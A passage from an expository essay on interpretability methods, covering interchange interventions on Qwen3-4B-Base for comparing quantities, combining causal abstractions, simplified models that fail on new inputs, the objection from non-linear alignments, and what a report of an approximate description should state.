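Sasaki and colleagues also tested the descriptions with swaps. They ran the model on one comparison, but replaced the part of its activity aligned with the numeral difference with the same part from a second comparison, and did the same for the unit difference using a third. Suppose the second comparison is 110 cm or 1.2 m, with a numeral difference of +1.96, and the third is 2 mm or 3 m, with a unit difference of −3. The sum is −1.04, so the model should now prefer the second quantity in the first comparison.

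They tested rival descriptions in the same way, giving each the same total of 1,024 rotated coordinates. The swaps worked best at the last token of the second unit, where the model has just read everything it needs. Half of the swaps should have changed the answer and half should not, so an IIA of 0.5 is chance. One check used exactly matched pairs of inputs for all the descriptions, and averaged the results over three layers of Qwen3-4B-Base:

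| Variables swapped | IIA |
|---|---|
| Numeral difference and unit difference | 0.891 |
| Both quantities in a common unit | 0.808 |
| Numeral difference and each unit separately | 0.805 |
| Each numeral and each unit separately | 0.777 |

When the researchers swapped the two aligned parts or used random rotations, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) fell to about chance. The two differences also performed best in most layers of six models.

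These results are good evidence of which variables the model represents, but not evidence that it uses only coarse versions of them, because the researchers computed the expected answer from the exact sum of the two differences. A network that represented both differences precisely and added them without error would score 100% on this test. It would also be following the correct rule, since the sign of that sum always gives the larger quantity. Subtracting logarithms is a valid way to compare quantities, even though it never converts them to a common unit.

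The results for mixed metric and imperial lengths illustrate the difference between the two claims. The signs explained nothing near the boundary, but swapping the two differences still worked better than swapping the rival variables. The case for coarse cues therefore depends on the surrogates. Researchers could use swaps to test for coarse cues by also computing the expected answers from signs or thresholds, then comparing the two predictions on swaps where they disagree.

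The researchers themselves allow that heuristic and exact computation may coexist in one model.

### Different descriptions for different inputs

An IIA of 0.891 means that the description fails to predict the model's output for about one swap in nine. These failures could be scattered at random, or the description could be exactly right for most inputs and wrong for the rest. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) examine such partial success and try to find the inputs on which each description holds.

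The experiment used GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10, a task with 1,000 possible inputs. The model did this perfectly. For each of its 12 layers, the experiment tested seven descriptions of what the model had computed so far: one of the three numbers alone, the sum of one of the three pairs, or the sum of all three.

Up to layer 4, each number was available separately, and by layer 11 only the total was. Between those layers, no description based on a single number or a pair fitted fully. The sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the sums of the other pairs, probably because the network processes text from left to right, so when it processes the second number it can use the first but not the third.

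The sum of all three fitted perfectly in every layer, including those where the network had evidently not added anything yet. This description has no intermediate steps between the inputs and their sum, so its swap replaces everything that affects the answer. The network then gives the answer to the other input, which it always gets right, so the test would have succeeded whatever method the network used to add. A description with no internal structure is always faithful because it makes no claim about the inside of the network that could be false.

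For the layers in between, Pîslar and colleagues combine descriptions, so that one applies to some inputs and another to others. The method has four steps:

1. For each description, try the swap in both directions for every pair of inputs. The pair scores 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
2. Choose a threshold for faithfulness, such as an average score of 0.95.
3. For each description, start with the inputs that succeed most often and keep adding inputs until the average would fall below the threshold. Keep the description that covers the most inputs.
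4. Repeat with the remaining inputs and descriptions. Leave any inputs that no description can cover to the one without internal structure.

The strength of the result is the share of inputs covered by a description that has internal structure. In the paper's worked example, with eight inputs and a threshold of 0.4, one description covers five inputs with an average score of 0.45. The other description fails on the remaining three, so the strength is 5/8, or 62.5%.

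Raising the threshold makes the description more faithful but leaves more inputs unexplained, so a result should state both the threshold and the share of inputs covered. In layer 7 of the addition network, combinations covered more inputs than single descriptions at thresholds of 0.9 and above. A second task asked for the truth value of 64 logical expressions. When perfect faithfulness was required, single descriptions covered at most half of these inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At a threshold of 0.8, every description covered all the inputs, so the results could not distinguish between them. Many swaps will succeed by luck in this task because the answer is only true or false.

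Some of the gain from combining descriptions is built into the method, which starts with the single description that covers the most inputs and can only add to it. The method also chooses descriptions for each input after seeing which ones fit, as Nguyen's program does with n-gram rules. The resulting lists of inputs therefore can't be used to predict which description will apply to a new input. A rule such as "the network adds the first two numbers first when the first is at most 3" would make that prediction possible. Pîslar and colleagues use a rule of this form to illustrate what a combination is, but they don't report finding one.

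### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

High faithfulness on one set of inputs may not carry over to another. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers on sequences of brackets, such as "( [ ] ) { }", nested up to ten deep. The task was to predict a closing bracket, which requires finding the most recent bracket still open. The networks were almost perfect on new sequences with unfamiliar patterns of opening and closing, but about 75% accurate on sequences nested more deeply than any in training.

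The researchers then simplified the part of the second layer that decides which earlier bracket to attend to. One method reduced the numbers involved to the few combinations that varied most across training sequences. With as few as four of these combinations, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, their predictions often differed, although the original still handled these almost perfectly. Someone studying only the simplified version would have expected the original to fail on inputs it could solve.

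Another simplification, which made the network attend only to the highest-scoring bracket, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better, so it would have led a reader to expect too much of the network there.

One explanation is that the simplified numbers kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which can be enough to find the right bracket in an easy sequence but not in a harder one. A feature that varies little in the training data may therefore seem negligible but still determine what the network does on unusual inputs.

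The problem also appeared in networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest differences involved copying names that had appeared earlier. Simplifying one attention head in one network reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. However, Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

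Friedman and colleagues expect that fitting the simplified model to a wider range of inputs would help in some cases, but not when an important feature accounts for little of the variation even in the wider data. Although their simplified models were automatic compressions of small networks, a rule in words, such as "the model prefers the larger numeral", can fail in the same way. The rule based on the signs of the two differences worked well for metric lengths but failed for mixed ones, and testing only metric lengths would not have revealed the failure.

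### The objection from flexible alignments

A more basic objection concerns the rotation that matches variables to activity. Researchers train it to make the swaps succeed, so some of the success may come from the training and not from the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment may be any reversible function instead of a rotation, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

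- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can
- no layer loses any information about the input
- each layer has some activity that would produce each possible output
- the network has enough room to hold the algorithm's steps in order
- the network solves the task

The researchers also showed that such alignments can be learned in practice, even for networks that do not solve the task. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The description's one variable recorded whether the two names reappeared in the same order or in reverse. With a flexible alignment, IIA reached 100% on untrained language models with random weights.

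A network with random weights scrambles its input but loses little of it, so a flexible alignment can recover the sentence from the activations, work out the order of the names itself, and write back activations that make the network produce the right name. The alignment then contains the algorithm that the researchers attribute to the network.

Sutter and colleagues give several reasons not to abandon the method. They prove that a perfect alignment exists, not that researchers can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In their tests, the flexible alignment had low IIA on names absent from its training data. Rotations, which can do little computation, came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and their success rose roughly as the model improved. But in some cases a rotation scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even a rotation may learn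 part of the task.

The choice of alignment also affects conclusions about where a network stores information. In a task of deciding whether two pairs of objects match in the same way, rotations worked much less well in a network's third layer than in its first two, which made the information seem inaccessible there. With a flexible alignment, the difference disappeared.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which alignments one allows. They think this choice should depend on what the explanation is for, and in particular on whether it predicts and generalises. They observe that most current work allows only linear alignments, which include rotations, and that nobody had yet found a variable in a pretrained large language model that required a nonlinear one. Allowing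 only linear alignments is a reasonable working rule, but it rests on experience so far, and researchers who look only for linear structure are unlikely to find other kinds.

This objection applies less to the quantity study than it would to a study of a single description. Its alignments were rotations, and all the rival descriptions had the same number of coordinates, so flexibility alone does not explain why one of them did better. Its control with random rotations shows that the alignment needed training, but not that the model had to be trained too. To test that, researchers would have to train the same alignments on a copy of Qwen3 with random weights. If the two differences scored well there too, and beat their rivals by as much, the result would be little evidence of what Qwen3 had learned.

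### What to report

An approximate description is useful only if readers can tell when to rely on it. A report should state at least four things about such a description. The example used here is "Qwen3-4B-Base prefers the quantity favoured by the signs of the numeral and unit differences, suitably weighted".

| What to state | For the signs of the two differences |
|---|---|
| Inputs covered | Direct answers about which of two metric lengths is larger, with numerals from 0.001 to 10,000 |
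| Measure | Share of variance explained in the log-probability margin on new comparisons: 0.817 overall and 0.763 near the boundary |
| Rivals beaten | The correct margin (0.690 and 0.022) and both quantities in a common unit (0.692 and 0.035) |
| Known exceptions | Mixed metric and imperial lengths, where the signs explain nothing near the boundary |

A description should state which form of answer it covers, as well as which inputs. When asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, a version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason before answering wrote out the conversion to 45.97 mm and answered correctly. The description of direct answers does not cover that model.

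A report of IIA should also state the value expected by chance, the kind of alignment allowed, whether the test used new names or numbers, and ideally the result for a network with random weights.

The rivals should always include the correct rule, in a form flexible enough to give it a fair chance. In a study with swaps, they should also include the description without internal structure. That description will always score well, but its score shows how much of a high IIA the network's accuracy can explain without any claim about how the network works.

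When a network follows a simple procedure with some exceptions, its description can include the exceptions or leave them out. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that follows a simple procedure except on one pair of inputs, which it treats as the same although they differ. Strictly, the network implements the procedure with that exception built in. But only the simpler procedure lets us call the exception a mistake, and it may also better predict what the network does on new inputs. A report can use the simpler procedure as the description and list the exception beside it, as long as the stated accuracy counts the exception as a failure.
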